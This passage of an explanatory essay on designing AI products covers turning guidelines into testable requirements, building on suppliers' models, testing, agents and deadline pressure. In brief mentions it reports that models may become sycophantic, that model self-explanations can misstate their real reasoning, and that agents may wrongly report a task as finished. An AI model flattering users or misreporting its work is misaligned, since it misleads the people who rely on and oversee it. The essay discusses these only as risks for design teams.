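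Problems appeared later. A product manager was satisfied with how a prototype looked but would not release it to a large audience without security checks and code reviews. One participant's database connections nearly always broke. Designers found that the tools produced convincing screens that didn't use the company's own component library. Some of these faults are probably rarer now, because the tools have improved much since mid-2025. Engineers still have to decide whether code that runs is also secure and maintainable.

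Li and colleagues also noticed a new source of distrust. Experienced engineers doubted AI-written code, while junior staff relied on it more and could lose standing by doing so. One engineer felt "a bit ashamed" to use AI in front of sceptical senior colleagues. People who conceal how they made a prototype are unlikely to share the prompts and failed attempts that would help others. The researchers recruited partly through online groups for users of AI tools, so the study probably missed teams that had tried the tools and given up.

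A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about who benefits. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app, and let half of each group use Figma Make, which builds designs from prompts. On the hardest task, adding a comments panel that opens with a click, access to the tool raised the share of product managers who finished by 38 percentage points but made almost no difference to the share of designers who did. Designers who finished that task were faster with the tool, but the evidence that it saved time across all three tasks was weak.

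The four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but their result is still informative because the tool mainly helped people who aren't designers. Such tools may blur the line between product managers and designers at least as much as the line between designers and engineers. The experiment can't show whether teams cooperate better, since everyone worked alone to match a picture of the finished screen. It also didn't include any tasks involving a model that could be wrong.

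First-hand accounts suggest that designers who build more still need engineers. In Adobe Design's *Unexpected lessons from an AI-assisted prototyping experiment*, a designer reports that working closer to the code "didn't reduce my reliance on engineering and product; it deepened it". Engineers tested the designer's ideas, built the infrastructure and set the limits within which rapid changes were safe. The software company Atlassian has created a job between design and engineering, the "design technologist", and says that its teams have more than 12,000 AI-powered prototypes running. It also says that 92% of its product managers and designers find that prototyping significantly improves decisions. That figure does not cover engineers, who are better placed to say whether the prototypes save them work.

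On this evidence, the division between designers and engineers has narrowed while teams explore ideas, and now appears mainly when someone must make a prototype fit to release. A working prototype is a very good leaky abstraction if the designer hands it over with the prompt, the test cases and the failures. If the engineer receives only the screens, the prototype is a finished specification again, and more persuasive than a drawing because it appears to work. It may also include the tool's default choices, which nobody deliberately made. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that people without technical training may accept these defaults while believing that they have unlimited freedom.

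A designer today could write a prompt for the to-do list, try it on 20 emails and see useful results the same afternoon. In 2022 that might have required a data set and an engineer. But a fault that affects 2% of emails has about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in a sample of 20. If the app processes 500,000 emails a day, the fault will affect 10,000 of them. The team needs an engineer and a designer to plan a larger test together. The engineer can run thousands of emails and measure the errors, and the designer can make sure that the emails include the parent's message to the teacher.

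Teams also need someone to be responsible for the result. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about using language models. The interviewees were comfortable when the model made suggestions and a named person decided. They hesitated when it took a larger part in the reasoning because, as a UX researcher said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams narrowed the model's task or added a review step to make the responsibility clear. Where they couldn't, they often left the model out, even when they expected it to perform well.

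## Turning a general guideline into a product requirement

Designers and engineers who work closely together still have to decide what a guideline means for their own product. Microsoft's eleventh guideline, for example, is that a product should make clear why it did what it did. This is sensible advice for both a film app and a hospital alarm, but only because it leaves out who needs the explanation and how to tell whether it worked. Each team has to add these details to turn the guideline into a requirement, which states what one product must do precisely enough for someone to check.

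Publishers could write narrower rules, but these would fit fewer products, and a team might not notice when a rule no longer fits. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that adapted a documentation template to one data set, then reused the adapted version for another that it believed to be similar. That version lacked sections that turned out to matter for the second data set.

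Most complaints in the research are about guidance that is too general. Deng and colleagues found this problem in more than 100 of the 161 papers they reviewed, from the earliest years up to 2025. Their count covers responsible AI guidance in general, not only design guidelines. Practitioners in several of the newer studies struggled to turn even their own companies' internal policies into daily engineering work.

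General guidance may not fit a team's stage of development, industry or type of product. Most fairness toolkits evaluate a model's predictions, so they offer little to a team that is still choosing its data. Lenders have to work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data, while healthcare developers want tools that include clinical guidelines. Even within one industry, standard fairness software suits models that sort things into categories, but chatbot developers need to judge whole conversations, including their tone. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something for a particular stage, industry or type of product, and most of that work dealt with stages.

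### One guideline in a banking app

Suppose a bank's app uses a model to spot possible scam payments, such as a transfer to a criminal posing as a builder. The app holds each one until the customer confirms or cancels it. The team wants to follow Microsoft's guideline on explaining why the system acted.

A bank's first attempt at a requirement might be "The app explains why it held the payment." Both the message "We held this payment for your security" and a list of all 40 factors in the model would meet that requirement, but neither would help the customer decide. The table gives a version that a team could build and test. The bank and all figures are invented.

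| Part | Requirement | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| User situation | A customer is sending £900 to an account they have never paid before. The app has held the payment, and the customer must confirm or cancel it, perhaps while someone on the phone is telling them to hurry. | Whose question to answer. The bank's fraud analysts would need a different explanation. |
| Required behaviour | The app names the one or two facts that led the model to hold the payment, in everyday words, and describes a common scam that fits them. It shows no percentage. | How much to reveal, since scammers can read the message too. |
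| Data needed | The customer's past payees and amounts; the model's score after the team changes each fact; earlier held payments that the bank now knows to be scams or genuine. | How far back to look, and which past scams are typical. |
| Test | In at least 95 of 100 held payments, changing the named facts to normal values brings the score below the level for holding a payment. Customers who see the explanation cancel at least 10 percentage points more scams than customers who see a bare notice, and at most 5 points more genuine payments. | All four figures. |
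| Person responsible | The product manager for payments, who can stop the launch if either test fails. | Whether this person should work in the fraud department instead. |

The first test is needed because an explanation can be clear but false. Suppose the model gives the £900 payment a risk score of 91 out of 100, and the app holds anything above 80. A data scientist replaces the new account with one the customer has paid before, and the score drops to 74. The data scientist then restores the new account and changes the £900 to the customer's usual amount, and the score drops only to 85. Only changing the account brings the score below 80, so the app should name the new account as the reason for the hold. A message about the large amount would sound just as reasonable but would give the wrong reason.

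The second test checks whether a true explanation helps. The designer shows 200 customers six held payments each in a trial version of the app, three of them scams and three genuine. Half the customers see the explanation and half see the bare notice, which gives 300 decisions about scams in each group. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points between the groups, and possibly more because each person's answers tend to be similar, so a pass mark much below 10 points would mean little. The team also sets a limit on how many genuine payments customers cancel, because a message that frightened everyone into cancelling would stop scams without helping customers recognise them.

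Two teams could follow the same guideline and reasonably write different requirements. In *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues compared the companies' guidelines with research on requirements and noted that explanations can conflict with security, cost and precision. A bank whose customers mostly fall for crude scams might have its app give the exact reason. A bank facing organised criminals who learn its messages and tell victims what the app will say could give only a general reason and have an employee phone the customer.

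The teams could also disagree about whether to show a percentage. Apple's guidance, as Ahmad and colleagues summarise it, favours a reason that starts with "because you" over a figure such as 97%. This suits a customer who makes one decision. A team designing a screen for fraud analysts, who may have to rank 200 alerts, would have good reason to show the percentage.

A written requirement still depends on all of these judgements, but a colleague can see that someone chose 10 points and can argue for 15 instead.

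### What 29 professionals wrote down

Few teams seem to write requirements in this much detail. Ahmad and colleagues sorted the advice from Google, Microsoft and Apple into six areas, based largely on Google's chapters, and left out the parts about interface design. They then asked professionals which items belonged in an AI system's requirements and how they wrote such requirements. Of the 65 people who agreed to take part, 29 finished the survey. Participants could name more than one role. Sixteen were researchers, 12 were data scientists and 11 were software engineers, but only three had worked in requirements.

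Ahmad and colleagues concluded that teams should cover all the guidelines in their requirements because at least one of the 29 participants had selected each guideline. That is a very low threshold, and the individual counts are more informative. Nineteen participants selected the guideline to explain how the product uses people's information, but only ten selected the one to explain the AI's limits, although Google and Microsoft both feature that advice prominently. Twelve selected the guideline to check whether AI was a feasible solution.

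Even these counts are hard to interpret, because participants selected items that they thought either were or should be part of requirements work. The survey does suggest that participants accepted the guidelines' general aims, since for each of the six areas, no more than six participants said that their projects left it out.

Participants mostly wrote requirements in general-purpose tools. Twelve used Word, ten PowerPoint and four email. The most popular formats were use cases, which describe step by step how someone reaches a goal with the software, and user stories, which briefly state what a user wants and why. Both come from ordinary software development. Twenty-one participants specified what the AI part of a system should do, but only 15 specified its data, seven the user experience and six any ethical requirements. Three wrote no requirements.

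Ahmad and colleagues suspect that such basic tools lead to poor AI systems, and they call for new ones. Their survey can't test this, because they did not examine anyone's requirements or products. The banking requirement fits in a Word table, so Word does not prevent a team from writing a good one. But a writer who starts from a blank page in a hurry may leave out the data needed or the test, which a template with a space for each would easily fix.

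A template would not solve the most common difficulty. Of the 29 participants, 17 reported being unsure what AI models can and cannot do. Someone who doesn't know whether a model can produce explanations for its outputs has no basis for requiring them.

### Checklists that teams rewrite

One way to make guidance more specific is to write it with the people who will use it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) did this with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews and a draft checklist that followed a product through six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. In 27 workshops, participants then attached notes to items they wanted to change and used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult for their team. The researchers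 revised the checklist after each of two rounds.

Participants felt strongly that the checklist items had to fit the way they already worked. Many existing checklists go through one principle at a time, but these practitioners wanted questions at points when development pauses anyway. Most expected it would still be hard to ask people outside the team for their views, and several said the same about monitoring fairness after launch, even though their teams already monitored things like speed and revenue.

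One participant described a form used in privacy reviews, with one or two rows filled in as examples and the rest left blank. The examples make a general question more specific without answering it for every case. A bank could likewise give its teams the explanation requirement for held payments and let them write one for rejected loans.

The study produced a checklist but did not follow any team that used it to build a product. In 2024 Madaio and colleagues returned to the checklist and asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own work while thinking aloud. Only four had used an AI fairness or ethics checklist before, so most of the others were describing what they would do.

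A healthcare team had gone through the checklist at the start of a project and added its own concerns, such as protecting patients' information. Another participant wanted to group the items by theme instead of by the six stages. The hardest part was turning items into tasks. One participant loved the item that asks whom the system will give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

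Participants usually expected a product or project manager to adapt the checklist. They were less sure who would decide whether the team had completed an item. One participant said that nobody clearly owned the adapted version, so it did not develop. The team in the banking example avoids this problem by naming someone who can stop the launch.

Adapting the checklist takes time, but it helps a team understand and explain its decisions. When someone later asked why the healthcare team's model included race or gender, the team could refer back to its early discussion, in which members had agreed that they needed this information to measure whether the model affected groups differently. If a publisher had supplied a finished rule, the team would have saved a meeting but might not have understood the reason for it. This is the best argument for keeping some guidance general, as long as the team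 holds the discussion.

Teams can save some of the effort by using existing procedures. One participant wanted to add fairness questions to the privacy review, with as little visible change as possible, because colleagues already had "review fatigue". Madaio and colleagues warn that privacy concerns could then crowd out fairness.

### Guidelines sorted by role

People on the same team need different parts of the guidance. In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) assign each of their 22 guidelines for responsible AI to the roles and phases of work where it applies. For example, everyone sees the guideline on identifying a system's intended uses, but only engineers and researchers see the one on environmental impact. Sixteen of the guidelines draw on practices from 17 research papers, refined with AI developers, and the other six were added after discussions with experts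 on technical standards.

An online tool presents the guidelines one at a time as cards. The user first says whether the team has done what the card recommends and, if so, how. If not, the user either writes how the team could do it in future or puts the card on a pile of guidelines that don't apply. This makes the team record how each general guideline relates to its project, including why it thinks it has already followed one.

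The ninth guideline, which applies to the banking example, recommends "mechanisms for interpretable outputs", such as showing how much each factor contributed to a result. This is more specific than Microsoft's wording, because the data scientist now knows what to calculate. But a customer with a held payment can't act on a ranking of 40 factors, so the team still has to choose one or two and test the message. Constantinides and colleagues deliberately described what teams should do and left out how to do it.

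Fourteen people at one large technology company tried the guidelines. Each spent up to 20 minutes with the guidelines and up to 20 with the fairness checklist from the 2020 study, thinking about a current project. On a standard usability questionnaire, the guidelines scored an average of 66 out of 100 and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 found the guidelines valuable for raising awareness and learning about responsible AI.

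Participants were shown the guidelines as interactive cards and the checklist as items on a web page. This favoured the guidelines and could explain much of the difference. The study also provides little support for the claim that people in non-technical roles can use the guidelines, because all 14 participants, including the three designers, had expertise in fields such as machine learning or computer vision, and 13 had doctorates.

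Constantinides and colleagues acknowledge that they measured ease of use, not whether the guidelines work. One participant still wanted advice on the challenges specific to their project. Sorting guidelines by role gives each person less to read, but it does not adapt the remaining guidelines to the product.

### Guidance inside the tools

Cards and checklists help only if someone opens them. Farsight, a tool for people who build applications on language models, shows developers possible harms as they write prompts. According to Deng and colleagues, its makers designed it with ten AI practitioners from industry so that it would fit into early prototyping. A warning is useful at that stage because the developer may only have to change a sentence or drop an idea that took an afternoon. The developer still has to judge which harms are likely and what to do about them. Designing the tool with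 practitioners makes it more likely to suit their work, but that alone doesn't show that their products cause less harm.

Teams can also put guidance into the instructions for AI agents that write software. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 guidelines that could be used this way. They cover how developers should use AI in their own work rather than how a product should treat its users, but the method could work for both.

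In 2025 the researchers asked 860 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. They turned the answers into guidelines, and a year later 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated them. On average, the developers found a guideline clear in 92% of ratings and relevant in 91%, and wanted to adopt it in 89%. However, only about 8% of the developers invited at Microsoft responded, and developers who want to adopt a guideline may still not follow it when they are busy.

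One of the most popular guidelines is for developers to demand that AI back its claims with evidence and state its assumptions and uncertainty. Of those with an opinion, 99% wanted to adopt it. In practice, they asked for links to source documents and particular places in the code. A bank customer would find these links useless as an explanation, although they follow from much the same principle as the message about a new account.

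Choudhuri and colleagues propose turning the guidelines into "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. One skill could make an agent split its changes into parts a person can review, and stop before any change with serious consequences. Another could send the agent's work to a different model for review, because one guideline prohibits AI from certifying its own output. Each team can edit the files to suit its work. The researchers offer an online tool that generates skills, but they have not yet tested whether agents produce better results with them.

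The bank's team could turn its requirement into a skill. An agent using the skill would rerun the first test whenever it changed the model's inputs or the wording of the message, and would stop if fewer than 95 of 100 payments passed. This would work because the team had already decided what a good explanation was. If the team gave the agent only Microsoft's general guideline, the agent would have to interpret it, and might well write "We held this payment for your security."

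An agent may also fail to follow an instruction. One developer in the study therefore wanted approval steps "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a program that runs automatically at a fixed point and can block a change regardless of what the agent has concluded. The bank could use a hook for its first test, but not to decide how much to reveal to scammers.

### The danger of box-ticking

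A team can meet the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Several practitioners in the 2020 checklist study feared this. One expected highly procedural processes to produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled that people had ticked off every item on a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure. A third thought that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game.

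Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

Madaio and colleagues responded to the objection by writing items that start a discussion. Their checklist contains no thresholds. Teams "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and define their own fairness criteria. The researchers modelled it on checklists in structural engineering, which confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Pilots and surgeons, by contrast, often use checklists to remember steps they already know. However, the researchers note that there is little research on whether the engineering checklists work. Open questions are hard to game, but teams can easily answer them badly, for example by reporting that they scrutinised their plans after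 talking for five minutes.

Another reply is that many teams without a checklist do nothing systematic. Participants in the 2020 study said they often noticed fairness problems by chance. One said that when a team has too much to do, the first things to go "are the ones that aren't official processes". Another said that engineers would optimise for any process the company established, and that "good things will happen". But optimising this way also leads people to game targets. A checklist is therefore most likely to help a team that has no process, and may do less for one that already discusses these questions well.

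Experience in other fields suggests that people treat a checklist less mechanically if it suits their work. In the 1980s, airlines seldom adapted the checklists they received from aircraft manufacturers, and pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, sometimes missing critical actions. Madaio and colleagues cite research on surgery which found that checklists were more widely used and more effective when staff had helped to design and introduce them. AI teams may respond differently, since an operation follows a more predictable sequence than product development.

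The banking requirement has thresholds, so the team could game it. For example, it could pass the second test by choosing scams that its explanation happens to describe perfectly. To prevent this, the fraud department could select the cases and use new ones for each test. The team can't use thresholds to decide whom the explanation is for or what to hide from scammers. It should discuss those decisions and write down its reasons, so that a colleague who joins later can challenge them.

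## Products built on another company's model

A requirement is useful only if the team can act when its product doesn't meet it. Teams that build on another company's pretrained model usually can't collect better examples and retrain it, as a bank can with a fraud model it trained itself. Most of the Guidebook's users were building on such pretrained models, which is why few of them used its chapter on data.

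### What the team can still change

Suppose a railway company builds a chatbot that answers questions about refunds using a supplier's model. The chatbot reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. A passenger asks whether a train that arrived 40 minutes late entitles them to a refund. The railway's software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. It then sends the model the question, the passages and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the passenger doesn't see. The railway's software screens the model's answer before displaying it.

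The team controls most of these steps. It can rewrite the system prompt, replace outdated documents, redesign the screen, block certain answers and track complaints. Some suppliers also let customers train the model further on their own examples. But the team can rarely see or change the supplier's original training data, which limits what later work can achieve. Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford report for industry, that if a dialect is missing from the training data, no control added afterwards can fully make up for it. If the model misreads passengers who write in that dialect, the railway can have the chatbot ask more questions or transfer them to staff, but the model will still misread them.

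The supplier can also change the model after the railway has tested it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that suppliers reserve the right in their contracts to change or withdraw a service at will. A small customer has little power to object, because it depends on the supplier far more than the supplier depends on it. A team that downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own computers can keep the version it tested, but it still cannot change the data the model was trained on.

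Teams often adapt their product to the output a model tends to produce. In *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (Parnin, Soares and colleagues, 2023), an engineer described asking a model to list a project's files in a strict format that software could read. The model kept making mistakes because it tended to draw the folders as a plain-text tree. The team dropped the strict format and wrote code to read the tree instead. This was sensible, but a new version of the model might draw the tree differently and break the feature.

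### Which guidelines need the supplier

The table applies some of Microsoft's guidelines to the railway's chatbot. The division is approximate because suppliers differ in how much they tell their customers.

| Guideline | What the railway can do alone | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the system can do | State that the chatbot handles refunds but not timetables | Nothing |
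| Make it easy to dismiss and correct | Let passengers close the chat, rephrase a question or reach a member of staff | Nothing |
| Show how reliably it works | Measure its answers to several hundred real questions | Warning of any change that makes the results out of date |
| Explain why it acted as it did | Link to the passages it sent to the model | A way to tell whether the model relied on them |
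| Avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes | Send the same question under different names and compare the answers | Information about the training data, and a better model if the answers differ |
| Learn from behaviour | Correct its documents and instructions | Any change to the model itself |
| Change cautiously, and announce changes | Test and announce its own changes | Advance notice, and time to keep using the old version |

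Explaining a model's answers is harder than it looks. A link to the refund policy shows what the railway gave the model, but not how the model reached its answer. The railway could ask the model to explain its reasoning, but Zhao and colleagues warn that such explanations can misrepresent the real basis for an answer and still raise users' trust because they sound plausible. The link is safer because passengers can check the answer against the policy.

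The railway cannot follow Google's advice to choose the model's reward function as a team, because the supplier chose it before the railway became a customer. The railway can still decide what its product does with an uncertain answer. For example, it could send every claim above £100 to a member of staff.

### Designing with an unfamiliar model

There is little research on teams in this position. Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI practice with generative models as "substantially under-studied" in their collection, which ends in August 2025. They also found little on how companies share the work on one system. In November 2026, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reported that evidence on the relationships between these companies was still relatively underdeveloped.

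For *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 23 UX practitioners and product managers, 17 of them at one large technology company. Twelve said that they or their teams often used models from other companies. Five could not remember where some of their models had come from. Many had learned about earlier models by talking to the data scientists who built them, which they preferred to reading documentation, but they often had nobody to ask about a supplier's model.

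Liao and colleagues then asked the participants to design a way for a social media company to stop people from sharing articles they had not understood. The design had to use a model the company had bought, which summarises an article by picking out three of its sentences. The participants received a slightly modified version of the supplier's documentation and the model's summaries of 20 articles.

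Only five of the 23 participants felt they understood the model well. They were three of the six with little experience of AI and two of the 17 with more. Yet only one of the six had looked at several of the sample summaries, compared with 15 of the 17. The groups are small, but the result suggests that a designer's confidence is a poor sign of understanding.

The documentation was still useful. After reading a list of possible harms, one designer realised that the feature might favour clickbait, because the model might summarise simple articles well and complicated ones badly. Nine participants planned to vary the feature by type of article. One wanted to summarise factual articles but not opinion pieces, having guessed from the samples that the model would handle opinions badly. This participant could not confirm the guess from the documentation, and the product would have needed a way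 to tell the two kinds of article apart.

Liao and colleagues concluded that documentation alone is not enough, because a supplier can't foresee every use of its model. They want designers to be able to test a model with examples from their own product. This has become easier since 2023, because designers can try out a language model by writing prompts. However, 20 examples reveal much less about a general-purpose chatbot, which can answer questions on almost any subject, than about the summarisation model, which had only one task.

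### Testing a model the team can't inspect

Product engineers have similar difficulties. Parnin and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and GitHub, interviewed 26 software engineers, 14 of them at Microsoft. All 26 were adding language models to products, and none had an extensive background in machine learning.

Ordinary software tests check that the same input gives the same result, but a language model may word its answer differently each time. One engineer therefore ran every test ten times and counted it as passed if at least seven attempts succeeded. This rule catches a feature that has stopped working, but it can miss a serious decline. If the supplier changes the model and its success rate on a task falls from 90% to 70%, the test will still pass about 65% of the time.

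A larger set of tests would catch more problems, but several teams struggled to maintain one. Engineers kept spreadsheets with hundreds of sample questions and answers, which they had to update by hand whenever the prompt or the model changed. One engineer tried to automate the tests and was told to stop because of the cost, so the team ran a few by hand after large changes. A team that tests only after its own changes may not notice the supplier's changes to the model until users complain.

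Watching how people used the product was also difficult. For privacy reasons, one team could see which features people used but not what they typed, so it knew that "explain" was the most popular command without knowing what users wanted explained. Google's advice to improve a product through feedback is hard to follow with so little information.

Two years later, teams still had trouble with testing. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom used models through an API (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). They found that teams could collect evidence of failures without knowing what to fix, because the cause might be the prompt, the retrieval or the model.

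To see how a team might narrow down the cause, suppose the railway's chatbot tells the passenger that a 40-minute delay doesn't qualify for a refund, although the company gives refunds after 30 minutes.

1. The team looks at the passages its software retrieved. If they come from last year's policy, the team replaces the old document.
2. If the passages are wrong for some other reason, the team pastes in the right one by hand and asks again several times. Correct answers mean that the search is at fault.
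3. If the answers are still wrong, the team simplifies the system prompt, in case one of its instructions is interfering.
4. If that doesn't help, the team sends everything to a different model. A correct answer suggests that the first model is the problem, although the prompt may simply suit the second one better.

The team must then repeat its other tests, because a new instruction that corrects the answer about delays could make an answer about cancelled trains wrong. All this takes time, and large companies may not do it much better than small ones. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% had proper ways of evaluating such products.

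Many teams relied on "vibe checks", in which someone reads a few answers and judges whether they seem right. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these as a necessary response to models whose output varies, and want teams to make them more systematic. A vibe check is a reasonable way to judge whether the chatbot is polite, but it is likely to miss a mistake that affects one refund in a hundred.

### Responsibility that falls between companies

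Even if the railway and the supplier each do their part, it is unclear who is responsible for some problems. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else contributes to a system. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The supplier doesn't know how each customer will use its model, and the customer doesn't know how the supplier trained it, so neither may know enough to assess the risks properly.

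One example is exam-monitoring software that a company sells to universities and that uses Amazon's facial recognition. If the facial recognition worked less well for some students, the software would too. The university would see only that the software flagged these students more often. The software company might not know why, and Amazon might not know that anyone was using its service in exams.

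Deng and colleagues cite this work as if it were based on interviews with practitioners, but it is a legal and conceptual argument that includes no interviews. It shows how responsibility could get lost but doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, the engineers who could not see their users' prompts and the designers who could not question a model's makers describe the same lack of information from inside companies.

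System prompts make the problem worse, because several companies can add instructions to the same model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own. Suppose the supplier's hidden instruction is to be encouraging, and the railway's is to answer in one sentence. The chatbot replies, "Yes, you can claim a refund!" and leaves out the 28-day deadline. Each instruction is reasonable, and neither company would find the fault by reading its own. The same problem can affect Microsoft's guidelines on social norms and stereotypes, because tone and bias can come from a combination of instructions that nobody has seen in full.

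*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The railway would then be responsible for the missing deadline, because it could have found the fault by testing the finished chatbot, and the supplier for a change to the model that it had not announced. This is fairer than holding one company responsible for everything, but working out what happened still requires records that belong to two companies.

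A contract could settle some of this by requiring notice of changes and naming a contact for faults. Large customers are best placed to get such terms. One engineer in the 2023 interviews worked for a company that had arranged with OpenAI to host a model internally, because the company did not want its conversations to become training data. Smaller customers usually have to accept a standard contract.

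### What carries over from 2019

Google and Microsoft wrote their first guidelines when most AI products classified things or made recommendations. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, the survey behind the Stanford report, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such principles "a strong foundation". But they want them extended because language models produce open-ended text, take on social roles such as companion, and reach very large numbers of people.

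The advice about users still applies because people need to know what a product can do, correct its mistakes and find a way forward when it fails. IBM's 2024 principles for generative AI keep much of this advice, with three of the six covering responsible design, users' mental models, and how far people should trust and rely on the product. Google also kept the Guidebook's six chapters when it revised them for generative AI.

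Advice that depends on how the model works needs more revision. A classifier produces a confidence score for a single label, which a designer can choose to show. A chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and Zhao and colleagues note that language models convey their uncertainty poorly. Precision and recall are also hard to apply, because they require a list of right answers. The railway can count correct refund decisions, but it can't score an apology the same way because there are many good ways to write one.

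IBM's other three principles deal with matters the 2019 guidelines hardly covered. A generative product may give different results for the same request, users create the result with it, and the result may be imperfect but still useful. These differences affect the interface. A film app can show its best guess, while a tool that drafts letters might offer three versions and let the user combine them.

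The Stanford report adds harms that build up slowly. People may rely on a model too much, lose skills they no longer practise or become emotionally dependent on it. A model may also flatter users by agreeing with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. A team can't find these harms by checking answers one at a time. Following older advice can even cause them. Microsoft recommends that products learn from users' behaviour, but if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a product that learns from ratings could become more sycophantic.

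Some of the Stanford advice is hard to follow for a team that uses another company's model. The report recommends that companies manage their data as an auditable supply chain. The railway can do this for its refund documents but not for the supplier's training data. The report also suggests that better interaction design may bring greater returns than small improvements to a model. This is more encouraging because the railway controls the interaction, but the report presents it as a judgement, not as the result of a comparison.

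Technical tips go out of date fastest. In 2023, toolmakers told Parnin and colleagues that models tended not to follow instructions containing "may" or "can" but did follow those containing "will". That may have been true of the models they used, but a team should test it again before relying on it. Another engineer had not invested in guidebooks because the technology was "moving so fast". This is a good reason not to write a manual about one model's quirks, but users change much more slowly, so it is a poor reason to ignore advice about them.

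### Agents that act over many steps

An agent carries out a task, such as clicking through a website to place an order, rather than only answering a question. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) noted that existing advice on designing such agents predated language models. They examined eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and discussed the results with eight practitioners. They then asked 20 people to book holiday homes or shop online with an agent secretly played by a researcher.

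The study groups what designers should consider under four headings: how users state their request, how the agent explains its activities, how users control it, and what they expect of it. The last three resemble topics in the 2019 guidelines, but each now applies to a whole sequence of actions. The study lists the decisions a designer faces but does not show which choices work best. People may also react differently to a real agent's mistakes than to a researcher's.

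Agents become less reliable as tasks take more steps. If an agent needs 20 steps to order a coffee, gets each one right 99% of the time and doesn't detect its own mistakes, it will complete the order correctly only about 82% of the time. A team that follows Microsoft's second guideline should therefore tell users how often the agent finishes the task, rather than how often it gets a step right. The agent itself may be wrong about whether it has finished. One engineer in 2023 found that an agent often "thinks it's done, but it's not done". Agents have become much more capable since then, but people also give them longer tasks.

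Users also need to be able to correct the agent earlier. A viewer can ignore a bad film recommendation, but a customer can't easily cancel a coffee that the café has already made. If the agent asked for approval 20 times to buy one coffee, most people would soon approve the requests without reading them. A designer might let the agent find the café and fill in the form, then have it show the customer the drink, the price and the collection time for approval before it pays. This approval keeps the agent closer to what Vishwarupe and colleagues call a tool than to a teammate, even though it does nearly all the work.

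## Deadlines, authority and outside pressure

A product team can have a clear requirement and the means to meet it, yet still release the product without doing the work. User tests and corrections take time, and someone has to decide that they matter more than the release date. In their review of 161 papers, Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

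That count is good evidence that the complaint is common. It doesn't measure how often the work loses out, because a paper in which a few interviewees complained counts as much as one that studied the problem closely. It also covers responsible AI in general, not design guidelines specifically. Better error messages may be easier to justify than a fairness audit because they can make a product more popular, but they still compete for the same engineers' time, as in the dispute over whether to include explanations in a first release.

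### Who sets the release date

Staff who work on responsible AI often say that launch dates take priority over their work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms. The firms had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, but they did not observe product teams at work.

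Interviewees said that senior leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and that product managers decided what the team had time for. One interviewee recalled the usual response to advice as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams seldom rejected advice on principle. Many teams asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when following the advice might mean starting again. Interviewees had better experiences with teams that consulted them while still working out an idea.

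Most of these specialists could not order a change or stop a launch. They needed a senior manager to do it, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to stand up for the ethics team. The specialists generally believed that product managers had the power to decide.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI at work or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. The interviewees thought their job was to uphold standards that senior managers had set, and they expected those managers to make the difficult ethical decisions. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked the product. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved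 this."

A known problem can go unresolved when one team wrongly assumes that another has dealt with it. Suppose a designer finds that a railway's refund chatbot misunderstands some passengers, and tells the product manager. The product manager assumes that the legal team has approved the chatbot, but the legal team has checked only how it handles personal data. The chatbot launches on time without anyone having decided whether the misunderstandings are acceptable.

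### What staff are rewarded for

A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Someone who delays a launch to improve an explanation may therefore have to wait longer for a promotion.

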